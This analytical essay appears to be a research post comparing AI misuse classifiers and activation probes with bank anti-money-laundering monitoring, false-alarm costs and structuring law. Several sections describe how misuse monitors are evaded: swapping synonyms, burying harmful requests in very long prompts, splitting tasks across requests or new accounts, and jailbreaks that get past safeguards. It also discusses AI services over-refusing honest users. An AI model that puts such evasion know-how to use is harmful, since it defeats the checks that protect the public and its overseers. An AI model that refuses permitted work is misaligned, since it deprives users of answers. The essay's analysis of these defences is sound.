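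Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in their recorded attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably made little difference.

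The probe and the classifier had similar training data, so their differences must come mainly from their inputs, which are the model's activations for the probe and the text for the classifier. Anthropic also argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. That may be true, but the recorded attacks are only indirect evidence, because the people who made them weren't trying to fool this probe. An attacker who can test requests against the whole system will search for ones that both parts miss, and may find some even if the two parts' mistakes look unrelated in ordinary data. The 1,736 hours of live attacks are better evidence on this point than the correlations.

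According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also kept Astra's training on dangerous biology requests separate from the training of its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This gives the classifiers a better chance of catching a request that gets past the model's own training.

### Swapping one feature for another

An evader doesn't always have to reduce what a monitor measures. Customers near the Mexican border could avoid monitoring by taking the same amount of cash across Yarbrough Drive. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik studied this kind of substitution in spam filters and found that a common way of simplifying the filters made substitution easier.

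Developers often drop features that seem to add little, such as rare words. Suppose a spam filter gives "cheap" a weight of 2 and has dropped "inexpensive" because few spammers use it. A spammer who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" lowers the message's score by 2 without changing its meaning. The smaller filter may be just as accurate on old messages, since nobody had a reason to make the swap before. Li and Vorobeychik proposed, as one remedy, treating interchangeable words as a single feature so that swapping them doesn't change the score.

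The theory explains why adding features can fail to help. A second keyword list offers little protection if an evader can replace those words too. A useful extra feature is one that stays the same when the evader changes the others, or that the evader can change only by giving something up. Examples might be the account where smurfs' money ends up, or what the answer to a harmful request would let somebody do.

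Activations probably provide some of this grouping automatically, because language models tend to represent synonyms similarly. Probes that use fewer layers perform worse, which also fits the theory, though a simpler explanation is that fewer layers contain less information. Neither point has been tested directly against attackers who deliberately substitute features.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar data

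A probe can do well on the kind of data it was trained on and fail on anything else. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on other material, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These long prompts were mostly harmless code, with a harmful request somewhere inside.

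The simplest probe averaged the scores of all the tokens, and it missed 99% of the long attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and 900,000 harmless code tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect when users hid harmful requests among many innocent ones.

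Taking the highest score instead of the average removes the dilution, but gives harmless text 900,000 chances to score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got better results with a small neural network that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. The table compares this network with two linear probes and a language model prompted to detect misuse.

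| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Neural network, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

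No monitor was best at everything. The linear probe with the moving average looks good in three columns, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-message security conversations. The neural network handled long prompts well but did badly when an AI model rewrote the attacks to disguise them. These results make it hard to accept that probes are generally harder to fool than classifiers that read text.

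Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked well, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tried. But their own overall error measure, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, is slightly lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) than for that probe (2.50%). Probes use so much less compute that a small disadvantage wouldn't matter much.

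They also got a lower error by combining the two in a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. One version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since deployed misuse probes for Gemini users, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic as users of cascades that start with a probe.

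Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Every monitor in their main comparison also missed at least some of the publicly known jailbreaks.

### Can one probe with a memory replace an ensemble?

The fourth prediction is that AI monitoring will follow banking towards using many features and networks. This would be in doubt if a single classifier that reads a whole conversation did as well as any ensemble. The classifier that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI for the model Beam comes closest to this so far.

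The probe reads only one of the model's layers. For each token, it reduces that layer's 5,120 activations to 64 features and uses them to update a running record of the conversation, stored as 128 numbers. This record makes the probe stateful, although even a probe without one benefits indirectly from the model's own processing of earlier text.

The researchers divided long sessions between users and AI agents into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. The classifier, a probe that keeps a running record, caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. A similar probe without the record caught 83.3%, and Kimi K3, a large language model given written instructions, caught 72.7%.

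These percentages exaggerate the differences, because the monitors flagged different shares of harmless chunks. The probe with the record flagged 10.8%, the probe without it 8.7%, and Kimi K3 7.2%. The monitors rank in the same order on a measure that compares them across all false-positive rates up to 10%. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect monitor scores 1, and these three scored 0.88, 0.84 and 0.78 respectively.

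For flagging whole sessions, the same measure was 0.95 with the record, 0.94 without it and 0.91 for Kimi K3. The record therefore helped much more with locating the harm than with detecting that a session contained any. Location matters if a service wants to stop one dangerous action and let the rest of the work continue. If the service only needs to choose accounts for review, the simpler probe does almost as well.

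The kind of memory a probe uses also affects its score. A probe that combined all earlier tokens with a fixed weighting scored 0.79 on chunks, worse than the probe that kept no record of earlier tokens.

Several other results favour language models. On isolated cybersecurity requests, three language-model classifiers outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates. They also raised fewer false alarms on harmless coding sessions, although they judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token. The probe was trained on labels from another language model, which gave it an advantage on data labelled the same way. The labelling used many model calls per case, while the competing classifiers got one.

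The probe performed worse on data from actual use than on data the researchers generated. At the stricter of two thresholds, it caught 92% of harmful sessions in the synthetic set and 73% in the set from actual use, where it also raised more false alarms. Bank researchers who test on simulated launderers should expect a similar drop with real ones.

Alfano and colleagues didn't combine their probe with a second classifier, so we don't know whether an ensemble would have done better. The toy calculation suggests that it would if the second classifier made different mistakes from the probe. The language models may make different mistakes, since they did better on isolated requests. The evidence so far shows that one well-designed score can work well, but not that AI monitoring can skip the ensemble stage.

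### Classifiers in use in late 2026

Companies publish less about the classifiers they run than about those they test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of June 9 covers two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable's classifiers flag the subjects of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI. For the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers. A company that offers one model in these two forms relies heavily on the classifiers to make the public form safe.

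According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 Just Got Released*, some versions of the Fable 5 service pass a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. Banks have no equivalent response. The switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. Switching models seems a sensible compromise for honest users, who still get an answer, and it would leave an evader with a less capable assistant.

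When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses classifiers, later detection and action against accounts as further layers.

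For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also has the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives the monitors more context. Banks similarly set different limits for different groups of customers. New accounts are the obvious gap, because they have no history to raise their risk level. The planning behind Astra's safeguards does allow for users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". But OpenAI describes the extra context as a measure for high-risk users, so someone who spreads a task over new accounts might not trigger it.

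For biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, the service has several chances to detect the misuse. It would have fewer chances with tasks that need only a few answers, like the four-piece programming tasks in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

The fourth prediction has therefore partly come true. Anthropic combines a probe with a text classifier, OpenAI factors in account-level risk, and Google DeepMind has found gains from cascades. Detection of account networks is much less advanced. Anthropic has tools that look for coordinated accounts, but the classifiers in this section mostly judge one conversation at a time.

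## False alarms and the cost of reviewing them

Misuse is so rare that most of what a company's classifiers flag may be harmless, however well the company combines them. Banks have had this problem for decades, and their records give some idea of what reviewing false alarms costs.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.9% of the flags are correct.

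The 0.05% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues measured that refusal rate on real traffic, although their figure includes any correct refusals. The 100 harmful exchanges are an assumption. A company can count only the misuse it detects, so nobody knows the true number, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful share (assumed) | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
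| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about a fiftieth of its assumed level.

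A classifier like this is still useful, because a flagged exchange has about a 1 in 54 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 for exchanges overall. It also reduces the number of exchanges to review from 10 million to 5,095, which is feasible, though at five minutes each they would take one person more than ten weeks of full-time work. Nahimana and Gaba treat review capacity as the main limit on any bank's monitoring, because a system that raises more alerts than investigators can handle is unworkable however well it detects crime.

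Reviewing accounts with repeated flags, instead of every flagged exchange, could remove many false alarms. An honest user who has 100 exchanges with the service has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of two or more if the mistakes are independent. Often they aren't independent, because a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may trigger the classifier repeatedly. This approach could also miss an evader who keeps opening new accounts, since none of them may ever get a second flag.

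### What happens to a bank's alerts

Writers on bank monitoring often say it has a false-positive rate of around 95%. They usually mean that 95% of alerts are wrong, not that the monitor wrongly flags 95% of harmless cases. By their definition, the AI classifier in the example has a false-positive rate of 98%, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000.

No original measurement has been found for the 95% false-positive rate. Nahimana and Gaba say that rates above 90–95% are "frequently reported", citing an earlier work. *State Of False Positives In AML Screening* (Rees, 2026), published on a software vendor's website, gives a range of 85% to 95%, based on unspecified "regulatory guidance and industry data". Neither source gives a count of alerts.

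The best available count comes from the 2018 study behind *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, the banking trade group whose figures the House committee used in its complaint about unread reports. According to the American Action Forum, the banks in the study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). If every SAR began with an alert, about 4% of alerts led to a report and 96% did not. The 96% is close to the usual figure for false alarms, but it covers one group of banks in one year. It also treats every closed alert as a false alarm, including any that an analyst closed by mistake.

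The Bank Policy Institute says only about 4% of those SARs led to any follow-up by law enforcement. That would be roughly 26,000 SARs, or one for every 625 alerts. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work, or $3,750 per SAR. The true cost of a SAR must be lower, because the money also paid for 5.2 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and other compliance work.

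Better models would reduce false alarms, but most alerts would still be false. Project Aurora cut false positives by up to 80% in simulations. If a real bank with 4 correct alerts in every 100 matched that, about 23 alerts would remain, and 19 of them would be false.

### How many reports do investigators use?

FinCEN publishes the number of reports it receives each fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | SARs | CTRs |
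|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

The House committee's other figure, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of CTRs, matches a GAO analysis. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million CTRs from fiscal year 2014 through 2023, and agencies opened about 9 million of them through FinCEN's portal in that time. Agencies had opened only 7.6% of the reports from 2014, even though older reports have had longer to become useful. Including copies that some agencies keep on their own systems, agencies opened about 4 million CTRs in fiscal year 2023, less than 3% of the decade's total.

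The number of reports opened is a poor measure of how many are used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the important details on a page of search results without opening any. Officials at one agency told GAO that even a search with no matches can be useful, because missing currency transaction reports may point to a weak monitoring programme at a bank.

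In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies said that CTRs were important to their investigations or prosecutions. The IRS (2026) checked 94% of its criminal cases against bank reports in fiscal year 2025, and two-thirds of the investigations it opened had a main subject with at least one CTR. Nearly half had a main subject with a CTR for less than $20,000, which is an argument against raising the threshold to $20,000.

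These figures are compatible with GAO's because most investigations can involve a report even if only a tiny share of reports is linked to any investigation. In 2025, 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime had links to SARs or CTRs. Yet FinCEN counts only 14,167 SARs that included subjects of those investigations, about 0.3% of the SARs filed that year.

The high percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. Banks file CTRs on plenty of honest shops and restaurants too, so finding one filed on a suspect doesn't show that it pointed to a crime. Tax investigators opened only about 35 cases a year from CTRs between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every 600,000 filed.

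Few agencies keep records that would show how useful currency transaction reports (CTRs) are. In GAO's survey, an estimated 13% tracked their use of CTRs. MeriTalk quotes GAO's conclusion that, without such data, FinCEN can't tell banks how effective their reports are. FinCEN surveys people who search the reports, and 91% of respondents in 2025 found the information valuable. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO had already judged the surveys unreliable.

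### Crying wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled how fines can make reports less useful. In the model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, and the government relies on the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank didn't report. If the fine is too low, the bank has little reason to look for laundering. If it is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that are probably innocent, and the government can't tell which reports matter. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, which gives investigators no more information than if it had reported none.

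An invented example shows how this works. A report costs the bank $500 to prepare, so the bank files one whenever

*q* × *F* > $500

where *q* is the probability that the transaction is laundering and *F* is the fine the bank expects for not reporting a real case. The bank has 100 transactions with a 20% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. Each group therefore contains about 20 real cases. Investigators have time for 100 reports and choose them at random.

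| Expected fine | Bank reports if *q* exceeds | Reports | Real cases reported | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| $500,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 60 | 0.5 |

Raising the fine triples the number of real cases reported, but investigators find almost none of them. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $4,500 fee would offset the effect of the $50,000 fine, because a report would then cost the bank $5,000, so it would again file only when *q* exceeded 10%.

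Takáts argued that US experience fitted the model, since fines and reports rose after 2001 while money laundering prosecutions fell. Prosecutions may also have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities. Banks have reasons to be cautious. According to GAO, regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations in each year from 2015 to 2018, although few of the violations were serious enough to risk formal enforcement. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

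The model is weakest in its assumptions about how investigators work. Millions of extra reports don't much slow an investigator who searches for a suspect's name, and one of them may name the suspect. The model fits better when investigators read reports to find new cases. The IRS takes part in teams that do this in 94 federal court districts, and every pointless report takes some of their time.

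### Do AI companies have the same incentive?

An AI company has less reason than a bank to raise doubtful alarms, because it bears more of the cost. A bank sends its SARs to the government, which pays people to read them. An AI company pays its own reviewers and may lose the customers it refuses. Cunningham and colleagues say that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would produce 38,000 refusals instead of about 5,000.

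The improvement is evidence against the fifth prediction, that false alarms will increase, especially since the newer system also resisted attacks better. But false alarms could increase again as classifiers cover more subjects. Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and distillation, where honest requests are common.

AI companies also face pressure to be too cautious, because one answer that helps somebody commit a serious crime could badly damage a company, while a thousand mistaken refusals may get no public attention. A company that fears blame might therefore refuse too many requests, just as a bank that fears fines reports too many transactions. Most of the burden would fall on honest users, who would lose time and go without answers.

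Excessive refusals could also make misuse harder to detect. Someone who splits up a harmful task often leaves a trail of refused requests, as in the tests by Brown and colleagues. If honest chemists and security researchers leave similar trails, a reviewer can learn very little from a history of refusals.

### Who pays for a mistake

Bank analysts close most false alerts without the customer ever hearing about them. A false alarm from a blocking classifier, however, usually affects the user before anyone has reviewed it. For example, a doctor treating an overdose may need to know immediately what dose of the drug is dangerous, so a successful appeal a week later would be too late.

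The average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly false flags are distributed. Beam's classifier, for example, flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as harmless coding sessions. Suppose specialists in sensitive fields account for 50,000 of the 10 million exchanges and receive 4,000 of the 5,000 false flags. The service then refuses 8% of their requests and about 0.01% of everyone else's. Although the overall rate is only 0.05%, the people best placed to use the answers for medicine or defence may find the service unreliable.

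Most false refusals do little harm individually, because the user can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If each one wastes $2 of the user's time, the 5,000 false refusals cost $10,000, or about $105 for each harmful exchange caught. That seems worth paying if the harmful answers could help someone make a biological weapon, but too much if they concern something anyone can find in a library. The share of correct flags is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to set the threshold.

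A customer whose bank account is wrongly closed may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and other banks may be reluctant to open a new account. FinCEN (2026) acknowledged in April that banks might come under inappropriate pressure to close accounts, and that treating all customers alike can lead banks to turn away entire categories of people. It is hard to say how often suspicion leads to a wrongful closure, because banks don't always explain their reasons and customers can't see whether a suspicious activity report exists. The regulators' September statement on what banks may tell customers could help a little. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), interprets it as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming.

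The Treasury is also considering whether reporting thresholds should depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS. This could spare many established businesses from reports, but it would help migrants and young people less because they tend to have newer accounts. It would also make old accounts more valuable to launderers. An AI service that trusts long-standing users faces the same trade-off.

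Higher thresholds would reduce CTRs much more than SARs. GAO reported that doubling both thresholds would have cut SARs by only 21% in 2018. To reduce unnecessary SARs, regulators would probably have to change what banks fear will happen if they don't file.

### The 2026 proposal to judge banks by effectiveness

FinCEN's proposed rule of April 10, 2026 would have banks direct more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones. In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked financial institutions to "measure success by the volume of paperwork". Under the rule, examiners would have to respect a bank's own reasonable assessment of its risks instead of substituting their own.

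The proposal separates the design of a bank's monitoring programme from how the bank carries it out. If the design is sound, regulators would focus on "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. One missed launderer should then matter less than, for example, months of unreviewed alerts. Bank regulators would also have to let FinCEN comment before taking major supervisory action, which should make their treatment of banks more consistent.

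FinCEN proposed a different reform in 2024. Banks and other commenters objected that it would add paperwork and that examiners might still punish a bank for putting less effort into low-risk customers. The new proposal replaces that one and, as the commenters had asked, uses wording from a 2020 law.

The public could comment until June 9. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators in April, but it published a similar proposal in July. There was still no final rule in September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised advice on preparing for one. On October 26, Morrison Foerster described the Federal Reserve's and other agencies' rules as proposals.

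In Takáts's model, the change would lower the fine a bank expects for an isolated mistake, so the bank should file fewer defensive reports. How much it would help depends on whether banks believe the promise. A compliance officer who can't predict which failures an examiner will call systemic still has a good reason to file when in doubt.

Regulators would also need a way to tell whether a programme is effective. A bank knows how many SARs it filed but seldom learns which ones helped an investigation. GAO pointed out in 2022 that the Justice Department's first annual report on how agencies use the data left out two agencies that track some uses. The IRS began giving banks feedback on their reports in March 2025. Unless other agencies do the same, examiners judging effectiveness may go back to counting reports.

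## Penalties, reporting duties and unmonitored alternatives

Splitting cash transactions to avoid a bank report is a crime, so the reporting requirement can deter launderers even when nobody reads the reports. Banks also have a legal duty to report suspicious activity, and launderers who avoid banks usually have trouble spending large sums. The law gives AI misuse classifiers much less support, and people who want to avoid them can often use a model without one.

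### A crime even when the money is clean

Before 1986, prosecutors struggled to punish people who split cash deposits, because several federal appeals courts did not consider it a crime. Congress created the offence in October 1986 in response to schemes for laundering drug money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, part of a manual for prosecutors. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, also covers anyone who assists or attempts structuring. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

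Because the offence depends on a person's purpose and not on where the cash came from, courts had to decide how much someone must know to be guilty, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack on credit at a casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report cash, Ratzlaf bought checks for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank.

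Ratzlaf admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports, but argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The court agreed by five votes to four. The structuring law already required a purpose of evading the report, and a separate provision penalized only people who broke the law "willfully". The majority reasoned that "willfully" would be redundant unless it meant knowing that structuring was unlawful.

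The majority thought ordinary people might structure cash innocently, although the government had replied that they don't. A shopkeeper could bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Treasury had once considered making banks tell customers about the offence, but dropped the idea.

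Investigators had rarely collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law, so after the decision prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked courts to reopen theirs. In September 1994 Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that a person structured cash, knew that banks report large amounts, and meant to avoid the report, so the shopkeeper in the court's example would now be committing a felony.

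### Seizures from people with lawful money

The IRS often pursued structuring through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner or even filing a criminal charge. Investigators needed probable cause to seize the money. To keep it, the government had to show that a violation was more likely than not.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of civil seizures from fiscal years 2012 through 2014. Of the 278 cases with enough information to judge the money's source or purpose, 26 had evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity. The other 252, or 91%, involved money that seemed lawful, mostly from businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. Investigators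 had established tax violations in 21 of those. In the remaining 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

The 91% doesn't show that most people who structure have clean money, because the sample included only civil seizures based mainly on structuring and left out cases that investigators had built on drug dealing or fraud. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove innocence, and the auditors thought the transaction patterns in many cases might indicate tax avoidance. But the programme's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of its structuring cases had no visible connection with one.

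Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure. They generally interviewed the owner later on the day of the seizure, before the owner knew the money was gone, and used the answers to establish knowledge and intent. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took the case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed too late.

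Agencies also had a financial interest in forfeitures. State, local and other federal agencies that joined an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. They received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million the government had kept from civil structuring seizures made between 2012 and 2015. The auditors suggest that one reason for the choice of cases may have been some prosecutors' preference for "quick hit" seizures, which ended in a negotiated settlement and freed investigators for other work. They don't say that the agencies' share of the proceeds drove the choice.

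In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring, whether or not the money was lawful, fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the year after. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, the IRS's head of criminal investigation, defends the earlier cases by saying that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources. He was right that the law allowed these seizures, so a later official could have reversed the policy.

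Congress made it harder to seize money for structuring with the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. According to the Institute for Justice, a legal group that represented some of the owners, the Act allows forfeiture for structuring only if the money has an illegal source or the owner was concealing illegal activity. Owners also get a prompt hearing after a seizure. JD Supra describes the change as a limit on what the IRS may seize, but structuring legally earned money is still a crime.

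### What an AI user risks

A user who splits a forbidden task to get past a classifier usually risks losing an account. Splitting a task into permitted requests is generally no offence in itself, although using the answers to break into a computer or build a weapon is, and so may be opening accounts with stolen identities. The sixth prediction was that evasion itself would bring penalties, either from companies or from lawmakers. Companies do ban accounts for it, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 deal with related problems:

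| Bill | Introduced | Applies to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | April 15 | Foreign entities that copy US models, and suppliers of fraudulent accounts | Public list, possible export restrictions and sanctions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Developers of the most powerful AI systems | Ability to shut systems down, duty to report incidents |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | July 23 | AI companies | Protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security |
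| BLADE Act | August 5 | Foreign entities that copy US models | Public exposure, possible export controls and sanctions |

As their sponsors and supporters describe them, none of the four would make it a crime for a user to split up a task. The two bills on copying come closest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models. Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes such attacks as typically involving fraudulent credentials, broken terms of use and bypassed technical controls. Those are forms of evasion, but the penalties would fall on foreign organisations that run distillation campaigns.

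Like the structuring law, the House bill would target helpers. The structuring offence covers anyone who assists, so the casino employee who took Ratzlaf from bank to bank also faced charges. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would have the government identify "fraudulent account network providers" as well as the companies behind the campaigns. The bill would also reach certain majority-owned affiliates, which should make it harder to escape a listing by moving the work to another company.

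Sanctions suit this problem better than prison sentences, because American police can't easily arrest managers in China. The House bill would let the president decide whether to impose the strongest sanction, a freeze on property. A Just Security article argues that this gives the government something to bargain with, while sceptics point to a long history of weak American responses to intellectual property theft.

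*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill's aim but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The history of structuring seizures is a reason to take this concern seriously. Congress wrote the structuring law with drug money in mind, and the IRS ended up using it against restaurants.

### Could evading a classifier become an offence?

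A law modelled on the ban on structuring would punish people for splitting up a request to get past a safety filter, whatever they wanted the answer for. Such a law is attractive because prosecutors could act before anyone got hurt and wouldn't have to prove that the person planned harm.

Proving that someone knowingly evaded a limit would be harder with AI than with cash. The cash limit is a single public number that applies at every bank. AI companies each write their own rules, change them with little notice and keep their thresholds secret. A user might also split up a question because models tend to answer short questions better.

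A refusal could supply some of the missing evidence of intent. Ratzlaf couldn't claim ignorance of the reporting rule after the casino had explained it, and a user whose request has just been refused at least knows that the service blocks it. If that user then asked for the same thing in six pieces, it would be fairly clear that they were trying to get around the refusal. But many honest people would also break a question into simpler parts after a mistaken refusal.

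Lawmakers would then face the choice Congress faced in 1994. Requiring prosecutors to prove that users knew evasion was illegal would protect most honest people but let many guilty ones escape. If intent to evade the filter were enough for a conviction, the toxicologist who works around a mistaken refusal would be a criminal, like the shopkeeper with $9,500. So would independent researchers who test classifiers, unless the law exempted them.

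Structuring cash also deprives the government of a report that Congress authorised, while getting past a classifier evades a private company's rules. A general offence of evading classifiers would let each company decide what counts as a crime by adjusting its filter. Requiring proof of a harmful aim would avoid this, but the law of attempt and conspiracy already covers many such cases. For most misuse, the stronger option seems to be for the company to act against the user's account. The user would get a chance to explain before a permanent ban, whereas the IRS asked for explanations only after it had taken the money.

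### Duties to report and freedom to share

Besides filing SARs, banks can share information with one another under section 314(b) of the USA Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. They must register with FinCEN, and the information must concern suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and the law protects banks from liability for sharing. If Ana and her four associates use five banks, account X's bank can ask Ana's bank whether her money arrived as cash.

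Even in banking, sharing information between competitors is voluntary. AI companies differ from banks mainly because they have no general duty to report suspicious customers and have less legal protection when they share information with each other.

Much of their sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and the agreement also covers information about suspected attackers and dangerous abilities in their models. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at its member companies but gives no figures.

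The companies have been slower to cooperate on distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect it. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the forum's director, Chris Meserole, telling Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. They worried about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members, so an evader could switch to one of their services.

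The collaboration bill of July 2026 would give AI companies something like the protection that banks have. It covers several kinds of serious risk, including distillation by companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and help with biological or cyber weapons. A company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in releasing a model, after notifying the Justice Department. People who advised the bill's sponsors wrote the Just Security article, so it isn't a neutral source, but the approach has a precedent in cybersecurity, where US agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress added legal protection in 2015.

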